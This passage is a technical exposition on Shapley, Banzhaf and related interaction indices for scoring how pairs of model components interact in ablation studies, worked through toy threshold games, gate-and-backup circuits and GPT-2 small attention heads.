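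Together with the recursive axiom, efficiency guarantees that for a fixed component j, the Shapley scores of all pairs that contain j sum to the amount by which j changes the joint contribution of all the other components. The single and pair scores together can exceed the total, as they do in the circuit, where the single Shapley values already sum to 1 and the three pair scores add another 1/2.

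The difference appears when the circuit has a third interchangeable component, D, so that the model succeeds if C and at least one of A, B and D are present. The three backups together add 1 when the gate C is present and nothing when it is absent. The Shapley scores of C with A, B and D are 1/3 each and sum to 1. The Banzhaf scores are 1/4 each and sum to only 3/4, so of the two indices only Shapley divides up everything that the gate makes possible.

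Rescaling the Banzhaf values to make them sum to v(N) breaks 2-efficiency. In the original circuit, A and B would get 0.2 each and C would get 0.6, but the merged player would get 0.5 instead of the 0.4 that A and B get in total.

Noise complicates efficiency as well. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show that when a language model's output varies from run to run, Shapley scores still add up if the researcher stores one result per coalition and reuses it, but may not if each calculation draws a fresh output. Even with stored results, the sum is the measured performance of the intact model, including any error in that measurement. Giving up efficiency allows researchers to choose weights that are more stable under noise.

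### Should the scores survive a change of granularity?

Researchers choose the units in an ablation study partly for convenience. One ablates heads, another pairs of heads with similar behaviour, and a third whole layers. If the scores depend on this choice, they partly reflect how the researcher divided up the model.

In *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) base their case for Banzhaf interactions mainly on this concern. They replace the usual list of axioms with four: symmetry, a version of 2-efficiency for sets, a limit condition and monotonicity. The limit condition fixes the score of the full set N at Δ_N v(∅). Monotonicity requires a set's score to be larger in one game than in another if its joint effect is at least as large in every context and larger in at least one. If the joint effects are equal in every context, the scores must be equal. Only the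 Banzhaf interaction index satisfies all four axioms.

Monotonicity rules out some competitors. If the output is c times the product of three binary features, a larger c should mean a larger interaction between the first two. The Shapley–Taylor index, another extension of the Shapley value, gives that pair zero for every c if it also scores triples. The Banzhaf score is c/2 (the paper prints c, but its own formula gives half that). The Shapley interaction index passes this test, though, since all its weights are positive, and it satisfies the symmetry and limit conditions as well. What separates it from the Banzhaf index is again the merging axiom, which for a set S without i and j reads

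I(v[ij], S ∪ {[ij]}) = I(v, S ∪ {i}) + I(v, S ∪ {j})

The circuit with three backups shows this for pairs. Merging A and B leaves a gate with two backups, and the merged player's score with C is 1/2 under both indices. Before the merge, A with C and B with C each scored 1/4 under Banzhaf and 1/3 under Shapley. The Banzhaf scores sum to the merged player's 1/2, while the Shapley scores sum to 2/3.

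Patel and colleagues motivate the 2-efficiency axiom with a film review that contains the word "isn't". Some software treats this as one unit and some splits it into "is" and "n't", and the scores of the two parts should add up to the score of the whole word. The same applies to two heads that a researcher treats as one. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) also suggest that 2-efficiency may be desirable when players interact in non-linear ways.

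But the guarantee covers only the two merged components. When A and B merge in the original circuit, the Banzhaf value of C falls from 3/4 to 1/2, although the model hasn't changed. In Patel and colleagues' example, the second version of the sentence also splits "absolutely" into two parts, which can change the score of "isn't". The sum is therefore guaranteed only if "isn't" is the only word that the software splits differently.

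The guarantee doesn't extend to larger groups either. Merging all three backups at once gives a player whose score with C is 1, while the three separate Banzhaf scores sum to 3/4. The Shapley scores do sum to 1 here, because the merger includes every component other than C. A layer of GPT-2 small has twelve heads, so the Banzhaf scores of those heads need not add up to the score of the layer. In *Dimensions of Power*, a survey of such indices for explaining AI systems, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn that scores computed under different groupings are not directly comparable, because each grouping defines a different game. Merging a single pair is an exception for Banzhaf scores, which is useful in a study that treats two similar heads as a unit.

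### A game in which every Banzhaf value is zero

Naudot and colleagues also object to the Banzhaf value itself because it lacks a property they call "success", which says that at least one player should get a non-zero score if v is not zero everywhere. For example, suppose a three-player game has v equal to 0 for the empty and full coalitions and 1 for the other six. A player adds 1 by joining the empty coalition, adds nothing by joining one other player, and subtracts 1 by joining two others. The average over the four contexts is zero, so every player gets a score of zero even though v is not zero everywhere.

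The Shapley value also gives all three players zero in this game, because it weights contexts of size zero and size two equally, so the gain and the loss cancel. Naudot and colleagues show that the Shapley value and the Owen value, a variant for players in groups, also lack this property in general. Efficiency doesn't rule out the three zeros, because the full coalition is worth 0.

It does help in a slightly different game. Let v be 1 for coalitions of one or three players and 0 for the others. Each player adds 1 to the empty coalition, subtracts 1 when joining either of the other players alone, and adds 1 when joining both. The Banzhaf values are all zero again, but the Shapley values are 1/3 each, because they have to sum to 1. This is a more serious problem for the Banzhaf value because the intact model performs well and no component gets any credit. However, attention heads are unlikely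 to produce performance that switches on and off with every added component.

If adding a player never lowers v, neither value can fail in this way. All marginal contributions are then zero or positive, so they cannot cancel, and Naudot and colleagues prove that at least one score must be non-zero unless the game is trivial. In ablation games, however, adding a player can lower v, as happened with the heads outside the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small.

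A better reply is to look at the pairs. In Naudot and colleagues' game, the second difference of any two players is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 when the third is present and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when the third is absent. Every pair therefore scores −1, which correctly describes three components that are redundant and interfere with each other. More generally, the scores of all non-empty sets together determine v, as Fujimoto and colleagues note, so they can't all be zero unless v is. In the game that switches on and off, the pairs score zero as well, but the triple scores 4.

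The objection does count against the common shortcut of ranking components by their single scores and then testing for interactions only among the highest. In Naudot and colleagues' game, this shortcut would discard all three players before testing any pairs.

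## Other ways to weight coalitions

The linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms allow any weights that depend only on the sizes of the sets involved. The Banzhaf and Shapley indices use two such weightings. Other weightings let a researcher focus on particular contexts, such as those in which most of the model still works.

### Weights that depend only on context size

For a pair i and j in a system of n components, let D_t be the plain average of the second differences over all contexts that contain exactly t other components. There are n − 1 of these averages, from D₀ to D_{n−2}. An index whose weights depend only on context size is a weighted average of them:

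I({i, j}) = Σ_t W_t D_t, with W_t ≥ 0 and Σ_t W_t = 1

W_t is the total weight of the contexts of size t, split equally among them. The Shapley index has W_t = 1/(n−1) for every size. The Banzhaf index has W_t = C(n−2, t)/2^(n−2), the fraction of all contexts that have size t.

Fujimoto and colleagues call the members of this family cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices. "Cardinal" means that the weight of a context depends only on its size, and "probabilistic" means that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The same construction for single components gives the semivalues, which include the Banzhaf and Shapley values. *SVARM-IQ* (2024), which presents a method for estimating interactions, also places the Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap indices in this framework. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap's highest-order scores have this form, so its pair scores belong to the family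 when the analysis stops at pairs.

A researcher who has measured all the coalitions can switch between these indices without running the model again. Software is beginning to offer this choice. For example, the method in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* can extract up to ten indices from a single fitted approximation of v.

### Contexts drawn with a keep probability

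Marichal and Mathonet generalize the Banzhaf index by replacing the fair coin with a biased one. Suppose that a researcher keeps each of the other components independently with probability p. A particular context of size t then occurs with probability p^t (1−p)^(n−2−t), and the p-weighted Banzhaf index is the expected second difference:

I_p({i, j}) = Σ_T p^|T| (1−p)^(n−2−|T|) × [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)]

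When p = 1/2, all the weights are 1/2^(n−2) and the result is the ordinary Banzhaf index. For other values of p, the index is the mixed derivative of the multilinear extension at (p, …, p) instead of at the centre of the cube. In the sum over dividends, a dividend that involves the pair and k further components is multiplied by p^k instead of (1/2)^k. With p = 0.9, a four-way dividend that involves the pair therefore counts at 81% of its size, compared with 25% under the Banzhaf index.

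Marichal and Mathonet start from regression. They look for the quadratic formula that best predicts performance when the squared error for each coalition S has weight p^|S| (1−p)^(n−|S|), the probability of drawing S. The coefficient of x_i x_j in this formula is I_p({i, j}). They also express the index as an average over random coalitions S that may contain i, j, both or neither:

I_p({i, j}) = E[v(S) (x_i − p)(x_j − p)] / (p(1−p))²

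This works because the factor x_i − p equals 1 − p when i is present (probability p) and −p when i is absent (probability 1 − p). Multiplying performance by this factor and averaging over x_i therefore gives p(1−p) times the difference between performance with i and without it. Doing the same to that difference with x_j − p gives the second difference times (p(1−p))².

The regression also gives scores for single components, after a small correction. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) shows that the p-weighted value of component i in the fitted formula is its own coefficient plus p times the sum of its pair coefficients. For the gate circuit with two backups, the quadratic fit at p = 1/2 gave C a coefficient of 1/4 and pair coefficients of 1/2 with each of A and B. The corrected score is 1/4 + 1/2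 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 3/4, which is C's Banzhaf value.

Marichal and Mathonet's definition also allows a separate keep probability p_k for each component k. The probability of a context is then the product of p_k for the components it contains and 1 − p_k for those it lacks. A researcher could, for example, keep early heads more often than late ones if losing early heads tends to break the whole model. When p_k = 1, component k is always active and effectively drops out of the study. Marichal and Mathonet note in their later paper that a pair's score doesn't depend on the keep probabilities of its own two members. A researcher can therefore ablate i and j half the time while keeping every other component 90% of the time.

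The index is symmetric only if all the probabilities are equal. In the gate circuit, the mixed derivative gives A and C a score of 1 − p_B, and B and C a score of 1 − p_A. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.5, the first pair scores 0.5 and the second 0.1, although A and B play the same role. If the probabilities all equal some p other than 1/2, the index is not 2-efficient, because 2-efficiency requires contexts of neighbouring sizes to have equal weights.

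### The interaction profile

Plotting I_p for one pair as p runs from 0 to 1 gives the pair's interaction profile. Three familiar measurements are points on this curve:

| Keep probability | Contexts used | Equivalent measurement |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | only the empty context | the pair's dividend, measured with all other components ablated |
| p = 1/2 | all contexts, equally weighted | the Banzhaf interaction index |
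| p = 1 | only the full context | joint ablation from the intact model |

Fujimoto and colleagues call the measurement at p = 0 the internal interaction index, because it ignores everything outside the pair, and the one at p = 1 the external interaction index. Both belong to the family, and each puts all its weight on a single context.

In the gate circuit with three backups A, B and D, the gate C and the backup A have a joint effect of 1 if B and D are both missing and 0 otherwise, so their profile is (1−p)². The pair scores 1 when measured alone, 1/4 under the Banzhaf index and 0 in the intact model. A profile can also change sign, as it does at p = 1/2 for two players in the three-player majority game, where Marichal and Mathonet calculate that it is 1 − 2p.

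A profile is a polynomial in p whose degree is at most n − 2, and its shape depends on interactions among larger sets. Marichal and Mathonet give a formula for moving from one keep probability p to another, p′:

I_p′(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} (p′ − p)^(|T|−|S|) × I_p(T)

This is a Taylor expansion. When p = 1/2, the first term is the pair's own Banzhaf score. The second is p′ − 1/2 times the sum of the Banzhaf scores of all triples that contain the pair, so this sum is the slope of the profile at its midpoint. In the circuit with two backups, the pair A and B scores −1/2 and the triple scores −1, so the profile is −1/2 − (p′ − 1/2) = −p′. If a pair takes part in no larger interactions, its joint effect doesn't depend on other components, so its profile is flat and every index in the family gives it the same score.

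### Shapley and Banzhaf as averages over p

The Shapley interaction index is the average height of the profile:

I_Shapley({i, j}) = ∫₀¹ I_p({i, j}) dp

For a given p, the probability of drawing a context of size t is C(n−2, t) p^t (1−p)^(n−2−t). Averaging this over all p between 0 and 1 gives every size the same total weight, 1/(n−1), which is how the Shapley index is defined. For C and A in the circuit with three backups, the average of (1−p)² is 1/3, which is the Shapley score of that pair.

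Marichal and Mathonet interpret this in terms of unknown keep probabilities. If all components share one unknown probability, averaging over its possible values gives the Shapley index. If each component has its own unknown probability, averaging over the whole cube of possible probabilities gives the Banzhaf index. They credit Philip Straffin with earlier work on similar integrals for voting power.

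Each component is kept half the time in both cases, but sharing one probability p makes their presence correlated. If one component is present, p is probably high, so the others are more likely to be present too. Two given components are both kept with probability 1/3 under a shared p and 1/4 under separate ones. This correlation makes nearly empty and nearly complete contexts much more common under the Shapley index than under the Banzhaf index. With separate probabilities, only each component's mean probability matters. Marichal and Mathonet prove that any independent distributions with mean 1/2 give the Banzhaf index.

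A formula from Fujimoto and colleagues shows exactly how far apart the two indices can be. For a pair, it gives

I_Shapley = I_Banzhaf + (1/12) × Q₄ + (1/80) × Q₆ + …

where Q₄ is the sum of the Banzhaf scores of all four-component sets that contain the pair, Q₆ is the corresponding sum for sets of six, and so on. Sets with an odd number of components drop out because their contributions above and below p = 1/2 cancel. In the circuit with three backups, the only set of four has a Banzhaf score of 1, so the gap for C and A is 1/12, which is the difference between 1/3 and 1/4. The coefficients are small, but the number of sets grows quickly. With ten components, each pair belongs to 28 sets of four and 70 sets of six.

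*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses the integral to calculate Shapley interactions for decision trees, by evaluating the p-weighted index at a few fixed values of p and taking a weighted sum. With m values, this method, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2m − 1. With ten components, the profile of a pair has degree at most eight, so five values are enough. In the paper's experiments, eight values reached the limit of the computer's precision, even for trees where guaranteed exactness would require 24. The method computed pair scores 4 to 58 times as fast as the standard algorithm on the same processor, and the code is now part of XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models. With only one value, the method evaluates the profile at p = 1/2, so the Banzhaf index is the simplest approximation of this kind to the Shapley index. It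 is exact when the profile is a straight line.

### Beta weightings and the chaining index

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that every cardinal-probabilistic index is an average of the profile over a unique distribution of p. That distribution is a point mass at 1/2 for Banzhaf and uniform for Shapley.

The theorem requires an index that is defined for systems of every size and doesn't change when someone adds a component that does nothing. This excludes some simple weightings. Suppose a researcher with ten components uses only contexts of size four, weighted 1/70 each, and then adds an inert eleventh component. The weight of each old context must now be divided between two new ones, one with the inert component and one without. Old contexts of size three had no weight, so new contexts of sizes three and four can't have any. Old contexts of size five had none either, so new contexts of sizes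 five and six can't have any. But the weight of each old context of size four must go to new contexts of sizes four and five, so no valid weights exist for the larger system.

Beta distributions are convenient for the average because their two parameters control both the typical keep probability and the spread around it. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to p^(α−1) (1−p)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α+β), so raising α relative to β shifts weight from sparse contexts toward those with many components. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution and gives the Shapley index. As α and β grow while staying equal, the distribution narrows around 1/2 and the index approaches the Banzhaf index.

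Several existing indices are Beta weightings. When the analysis stops at pairs, the Faith-Shap pair scores use Beta(2, 2), which falls between Shapley and Banzhaf, and the Shapley–Taylor pair scores use Beta(1, 2), with density 2(1−p), which puts more weight on sparse contexts. The chaining index uses Beta(2, 1), with density 2p, which puts more weight on dense ones.

Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, define the chaining index by adding components one at a time in random order until the system is complete. When the second member of the pair arrives, they record the pair's second difference in the context of all the other components already present. The score is the average over all n! orders. The contexts tend to be large because the difference is recorded at the later of the two arrivals. With ten components, a member of the pair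 arrives last in 1/5 of the orders, so the context of all eight other components gets a weight of 1/5. Recording the second difference when the earlier member arrives gives Shapley–Taylor scores, and letting the pair join as a single unit gives Shapley interactions.

For larger sets, the chaining index shifts its weight even further towards complete contexts, because the density of p for a set of s components is s × p^(s−1). Its pair and triple scores therefore average over different mixtures of contexts, while the Shapley and Banzhaf indices use the same distribution of p for every order.

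### Where the weight falls with ten components

For a system of ten components, the table shows the share of the total weight that each index gives to each context size:

| Context size | Number of contexts | Banzhaf | Shapley | Beta(2, 2) | Chaining | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4% | 11.1% | 5.5% | 2.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 8 | 3.1% | 11.1% | 9.7% | 4.4% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 28 | 10.9% | 11.1% | 12.7% | 6.7% | under 0.1% |
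| 3 | 56 | 21.9% | 11.1% | 14.5% | 8.9% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 70 | 27.3% | 11.1% | 15.2% | 11.1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 56 | 21.9% | 11.1% | 14.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 28 | 10.9% | 11.1% | 12.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |
| 7 | 8 | 3.1% | 11.1% | 9.7% | 17.8% | 38.3% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.4% | 11.1% | 5.5% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 3 to 5 together | 182 | 71% | 33% | 44% | 33% | 4% |

Naudot and colleagues describe the Banzhaf weighting as simpler and less "informed" because it ignores coalition size. Most coalitions contain about half the components, so ignoring size concentrates the index on a half-ablated model. The Banzhaf index puts 71% of its weight on contexts with three to five other components, compared with 33% for the Shapley index.

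The concentration gets stronger as the system grows. When the components are the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, there are 142 other heads for each pair. The average context contains 71 of them, with a standard deviation of about 6, and about 96% of the Banzhaf weight falls on contexts with 59 to 83 heads. Contexts that keep at least three quarters of the other heads get less than a billionth of the Banzhaf weight, while the Shapley index gives them a quarter of its weight.

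A keep probability p above 1/2 shifts the concentration but doesn't remove it. The average number of missing components is (n−2)(1−p), which at p = 0.9 is 0.8 in the ten-component system and about 14 in GPT-2 small. To study the loss of about one other head in GPT-2 small, a researcher would need p ≈ 0.993. Scores from two studies that both use p = 0.9 may therefore reflect very different amounts of damage.

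### What each weighting measures

These differences make the choice of weights partly a choice of research question:

| Weighting | What a researcher can find out |
|---|---|
| p = 0 | whether two components do something together without any help |
| p = 1 | whether two components depend on or replace each other in the model as people use it |
| p close to 1 | the same, when a few other components may also be missing |
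| Banzhaf | how a pair interacts in a typical coalition out of all possible ones |
| Shapley | how a pair interacts on average when every amount of ablation is equally likely |
| Chaining | how a pair interacts when its second member joins a system assembled in random order |

To test whether one head backs up another in normal use, researchers should therefore look near p = 1. Values near p = 0 are better for finding a small circuit that works in isolation, because the rest of the model can't mask or replace the circuit's effects there. The Banzhaf index doesn't suit either purpose especially well, but it is a better choice for summarizing the whole set of ablations or for a study that needs scores to remain valid when two components are merged.

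Baniecki and colleagues tested keep probabilities of p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on CLIP, using 1,000 pairs of images and captions with image patches and words as the players. They argue for p above 1/2 because heavily masked images become unrecognizable and heavily masked captions become ambiguous, so the model's responses to them are weak evidence of how it handles normal inputs. To check how well the scores identified the parts that mattered to the model, they used them to choose which patches and words to remove. Scores at p = 0.7 worked better when up to half of the input was missing, and scores at p = 0.3 worked better beyond that. Each setting was most accurate for the amount of masking it emphasized, while Shapley interactions did well on average across the range.

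The choice of weighting mattered less in another test, which used captions naming several objects and measured how well the scores matched each word to the right part of a combined image. With four objects, the average results were 0.81, 0.83 and 0.85 for the three keep probabilities and 0.86 for Shapley, where 1 is perfect. These differences are no larger than the standard deviation across images, which was 0.06 to 0.07. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) has since applied the same framework to a medical version of the model.

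Independent draws also had a practical advantage. CLIP processes images and text separately before comparing them, so Baniecki and colleagues could choose image masks and text masks separately and combine every image mask with every text mask. A thousand masks of each kind thus provide a million coalitions. The researchers note that nobody knows whether the Shapley weights can be split this way. Attention heads don't generally allow this shortcut, since later heads depend on the outputs of earlier ones.

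## How the weighting changes which pairs look synergistic

The table below uses small games with simple rules to show how much a pair's score can change when only the weights change. In a "q of n" game, the model succeeds (v = 1) if at least q of its n components are present and fails (v = 0) otherwise. In the graded game, performance rises with every added component. "Pair alone" is the second difference with all other components ablated, and "intact model" is the second difference with all of them kept.

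| Game | Pair | Pair alone | Banzhaf | Shapley | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | any | 0 | +0.004 | +0.111 | +1 |
| 1 of 10 | any | −1 | −0.004 | −0.111 | 0 |
| 7 of 10 | any | 0 | +0.109 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | any | 0 | +0.250 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 of 4 | any | +1 | −0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | any | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Graded, four components | any | −0.1 | +0.100 | −0.033 | −0.5 |
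| Gate with four backups | two backups | 0 | −0.125 | −0.083 | 0 |
| Gate with four backups | gate and a backup | +1 | +0.125 | +0.250 | 0 |

No row has the same sign in all four columns.

### All components or any one

When a mechanism needs all n of its components, two of them have a joint effect in only one context, the one that contains the other n − 2. The second difference there is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the pair's score is the weight of that context, which is 1/2^(n−2) under the Banzhaf index and 1/(n−1) under the Shapley index. When any one component is enough, two components have a joint effect only in the empty context. The second difference there is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the scores are −1/2^(n−2) and −1/(n−1).

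For a mechanism that needs all of its components, both indices give each pair a score of 1/2 when there are three components. Each further component halves the Banzhaf score, while the Shapley score falls much more slowly. With 10 components the scores are 0.004 and 0.111, and with 20 they are 0.000004 and 0.053. The tiny Banzhaf score is a correct average, since almost every coalition already lacks another component the mechanism needs. But the components depend on each other completely, and a search for the highest Banzhaf scores would miss them.

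### Thresholds between the extremes

Now suppose that the model needs at least q of its n components, with q between 2 and n − 1. If exactly q − 2 others are present, i and j need each other, because only the two together reach the threshold. If exactly q − 1 others are present, either one is enough, so they are redundant. In every other context the second difference is zero. Counting the contexts of these two sizes gives the Banzhaf score:

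[C(n−2, q−2) − C(n−2, q−1)] / 2^(n−2)

In the 3 of 4 game, two contexts contain one other component and one context contains two, so the score is (2 − 1)/4 = +1/4. In the 2 of 4 game, one context is empty and two contain one other component, so the score is (1 − 2)/4 = −1/4. The Shapley index gives both sizes the same total weight, so the +1 and the −1 cancel for every q. With ten components, the scores are:

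| Components needed (q) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | −0.004 | −0.027 | −0.078 | −0.109 | −0.055 | +0.055 | +0.109 | +0.078 | +0.027 | +0.004 |
| Shapley | −0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.111 |

The two indices respond to different mechanisms. The Shapley index detects only the two extremes, which are exactly where the Banzhaf score is smallest.

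This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has 22 components and its performance is the sum of three separate mechanisms. A chain adds 1 if all ten of its components are present, a quorum adds 1 if at least seven of its ten are present, and a duo adds 0.05 if both of its components are present. Both indices are linear and ignore components that have no effect on a mechanism, so each pair's score depends only on its own mechanism. Under the Banzhaf index, a pair from the quorum ranks highest (0.109), followed by the duo (0.05) and a pair from the chain (0.004). Under the Shapley index, the chain pair ranks highest (0.111), followed by the duo (0.05) and the quorum pair (0).

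Patel and colleagues use threshold games to argue that the Shapley interaction index can mislead, because it gives zero to pairs that clearly interact. The objection is fair, but it applies to the Banzhaf index as well. If n is odd and q = (n+1)/2, so that the model needs an exact majority, there are equally many contexts of the two relevant sizes and the Banzhaf score is also zero. The Banzhaf score is positive for larger q and negative for smaller q. (The paper prints a different rule, in which the score is negative whenever 2q < n + 3. The 3 of 4 game is a counterexample, and the correct condition is 2q < n + 1.)

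In a threshold game, the interaction profile is positive below p = (q−1)/(n−1) and negative above it. The 7 of 10 game changes sign at p = 2/3, so its pairs score +0.109 at p = 1/2 and −0.116 at p = 0.9. Each score is correct for its own level of damage. When half of the other components are missing, the model is usually short of its threshold, and two more components may reach it together. When only a tenth are missing, the model usually has enough, and the two components mainly serve as spares for each other. The Shapley index averages over both situations and returns zero, so it doesn't show the change of sign.

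### Interactions that cancel

The smallest exact majority game is the three-player example of Marichal and Mathonet. Each pair has the profile 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the third player is present. The pair's interaction is +1 without the third player and −1 with it, so the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices are both zero. Indices that weight these two contexts unequally give a nonzero score, and its sign depends on which context gets more weight. The Shapley–Taylor index gives more weight to smaller coalitions and equals +1/3, while the chaining index gives more weight to larger ones and equals −1/3.

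A researcher who has measured all the coalitions can check for cancellation by averaging the squares of the second differences as well. In the majority game this average is 1, which is as large as it can be when v is 0 or 1 and never falls as components are added. The average of the squares also follows from the Banzhaf scores of all sets that contain the pair:

mean square = Σ_{S ⊇ {i, j}} I(S)² / 4^(|S|−2)

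Here the pair adds nothing, and the triple, which has a score of −2, adds 4/4 = 1. A pair score near zero is therefore weak evidence of independence if the pair belongs to triples with large scores.

Contexts of the same size can cancel too, and then no size-based weighting helps. Suppose that i and j together pass on the output of two other components, K and L, where K pushes towards the right answer and L towards the wrong one:

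v = x_i x_j (x_K − x_L)

The second difference of i and j is +1 if only K is present, −1 if only L is present, and 0 otherwise. The profile is p − p = 0 at every keep probability, so the pair alone, the Banzhaf index, the Shapley index and the intact model all give zero. The mean square is 1/2, which reveals the interaction. Separate keep probabilities for K and L also reveal it if they differ, because the pair's score is then p_K − p_L.

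### A sign reversal without harmful components

In the previous example, adding L can lower performance, and it is tempting to blame contradictory scores on harmful components like this. The graded game rules that out as a general explanation. Its performance is 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1 for coalitions of zero to four components, so adding a component always helps. Every pair has the same second differences:

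| Other components present | Number of contexts | Calculation | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3 | −0.5 |

The Banzhaf index counts the middle row twice and gives (−0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = +0.10. The Shapley index counts each row once and gives (−0.1 + 0.5 − 0.5)/3 = −0.033. The same 16 measurements therefore make the four components look synergistic under the Banzhaf index and redundant under the Shapley index. The double ablation from the intact model gives −0.5, which suggests strong redundancy.

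Splitting the game into parts explains the contradiction. Performance is the sum of 0.1 for each component present, 0.1 if at least one is present, and 0.5 if at least three are present. The first part involves no interaction. The "at least one" part contributes −0.025 to the Banzhaf score and −0.033 to the Shapley score. The "at least three" part is the 3 of 4 game at half size, so it contributes +0.125 to the Banzhaf score and nothing to the Shapley score. The Shapley score therefore reflects only a minor redundancy and does not reflect the threshold that produces half of the performance. But the positive Banzhaf score is a poor guide to the nearly intact model, because the profile, −0.1 + 1.2p − 1.6p², is positive only between about p = 0.10 and p = 0.65 and is negative near p = 1.

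The Shapley score in this game depends only on the first and last steps. Adding the first component raises performance by 0.2 and adding the fourth raises it by 0.1, so the score is (0.1 − 0.2)/3 = −0.033.

A similar rule holds on average in every game. Let step c be the average performance of coalitions with c components minus the average performance of coalitions with c − 1. Naudot and colleagues call this quantity the cardinality-based Shapley value, and use it to measure how much one more component adds when its identity doesn't matter. The average Shapley interaction over all pairs is

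(step n − step 1) / (n − 1)

Coalitions of intermediate size help determine which pairs score above or below the average Shapley score, but the average itself depends only on the average gains from adding the first component and the last. Suppose that a model loses no performance when any one component is ablated, and performs no better with one component than with none. The Shapley scores of its pairs then sum to zero, however strongly the components interact in coalitions of intermediate size. The average Banzhaf score can still be nonzero, because it gives most of its weight to the steps between the first and the last.

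### A gate with four backups

In the gate circuit, the model succeeds if the gate C and at least one of four interchangeable backups (A, B, D and E) are present. Two backups have a second difference of −1 if the gate is present and the other two backups are missing, and 0 otherwise, so their profile is −p(1−p)². The gate and one backup have a second difference of +1 if the other three backups are missing, and 0 otherwise, so their profile is (1−p)³.

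At p = 1/2, the Banzhaf scores are −1/8 for the two backups and +1/8 for the gate and a backup. Averaging the profiles over all p gives Shapley scores of −1/12 and +1/4. The two indices agree on both signs, but ranking the pairs by the size of their scores gives different results. The backups' redundancy ties with the gate-backup synergy under the Banzhaf index, while the synergy is three times as large as the redundancy under the Shapley index.

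This gap grows with the number of backups, m. The two Banzhaf scores always have the same size, 1/2^(m−1). The Shapley scores are 1/m for the gate and a backup and −1/(m(m−1)) for two backups, so the synergy is m − 1 times as large as the redundancy. This is because the Shapley index gives more weight to nearly empty contexts, in which the gate and one backup form a complete working circuit.

When the keep probability p is above 1/2, the order reverses. At p = 0.9, two backups score −0.009, while the gate and a backup score only +0.001. A p above 1/2 is therefore better for finding backups, although both scores shrink as p approaches 1 and may be hard to distinguish from noise.

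In this circuit, every double ablation from the intact model gives an interaction of zero. Removing two backups changes nothing because two others remain, and removing the gate already destroys everything a backup could contribute. Gong and colleagues found a comparable effect in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three primary name-movers together did about as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations (0.28 against 0.30), and redundancy showed only when the researchers ablated the backups too.

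### When all weightings agree on the sign

Two size-based weightings can give a pair scores of opposite sign only if the pair's average second difference is positive at some context size and negative at another. Every index with size-based weights is a weighted average of D₀, …, D_{n−2}, the average second differences at each context size. If none of these averages is negative, no such index can give a negative score. If one is positive and another is negative, putting all the weight on the positive one gives a positive score, and putting it all on the negative one gives a negative score.

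With ten components, the test requires nine averages for each pair, all from the same 1,024 measurements. The threshold games fail because their averages include both +1 and −1, and the graded game fails because its averages are −0.1, +0.5 and −0.5. Both kinds of pair in the gate circuit pass. The gate and a backup are never redundant, and two backups are never synergistic, so the weights affect only the sizes of their scores.

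A mixture over p is an index that averages the profile over some distribution of keep probabilities. Mixtures are certain to agree on the sign of a pair's interaction only if the profile never changes sign between p = 0 and p = 1. Otherwise, a distribution concentrated where the profile is positive gives the opposite sign from one concentrated where it is negative.

This second test is easier to pass, because the profile blends neighbouring context sizes. Suppose a game's performance is 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for zero to four components. The average second differences are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2, so the pair fails the first test. But its profile is 0.2 − 0.6p + 0.6p², which never falls below 0.05, so every mixture over p gives a positive score. Only an index that puts extra weight on contexts with exactly one other component could give a negative score. Such an index can't be extended consistently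 to games with added inert components, so the profile is the better test for most practical weightings.

Marichal and Mathonet prove that if a pair's second difference isn't negative in any context, its score can't be negative, even with unequal keep probabilities. A condition on the average at each context size isn't enough when the probabilities are unequal. The pair that passes on the output of K and L has an average second difference of zero at every context size, but its score is positive if K is present more often than L and negative if L is present more often.

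### Why larger sets cause the disagreement

If performance is a sum of effects of single components and pairs, every profile is flat, so all weightings rank the pairs identically. With three-way effects as well, the profile is a sloping straight line, and the Banzhaf and Shapley indices still agree. But the interactions measured with the pair alone and in the intact model are at opposite ends of the line and can have opposite signs, as they do in the majority game. An index can also differ from the Banzhaf index if its average keep probability isn't 1/2. The chaining index differs for this reason, since its average is 2/3.

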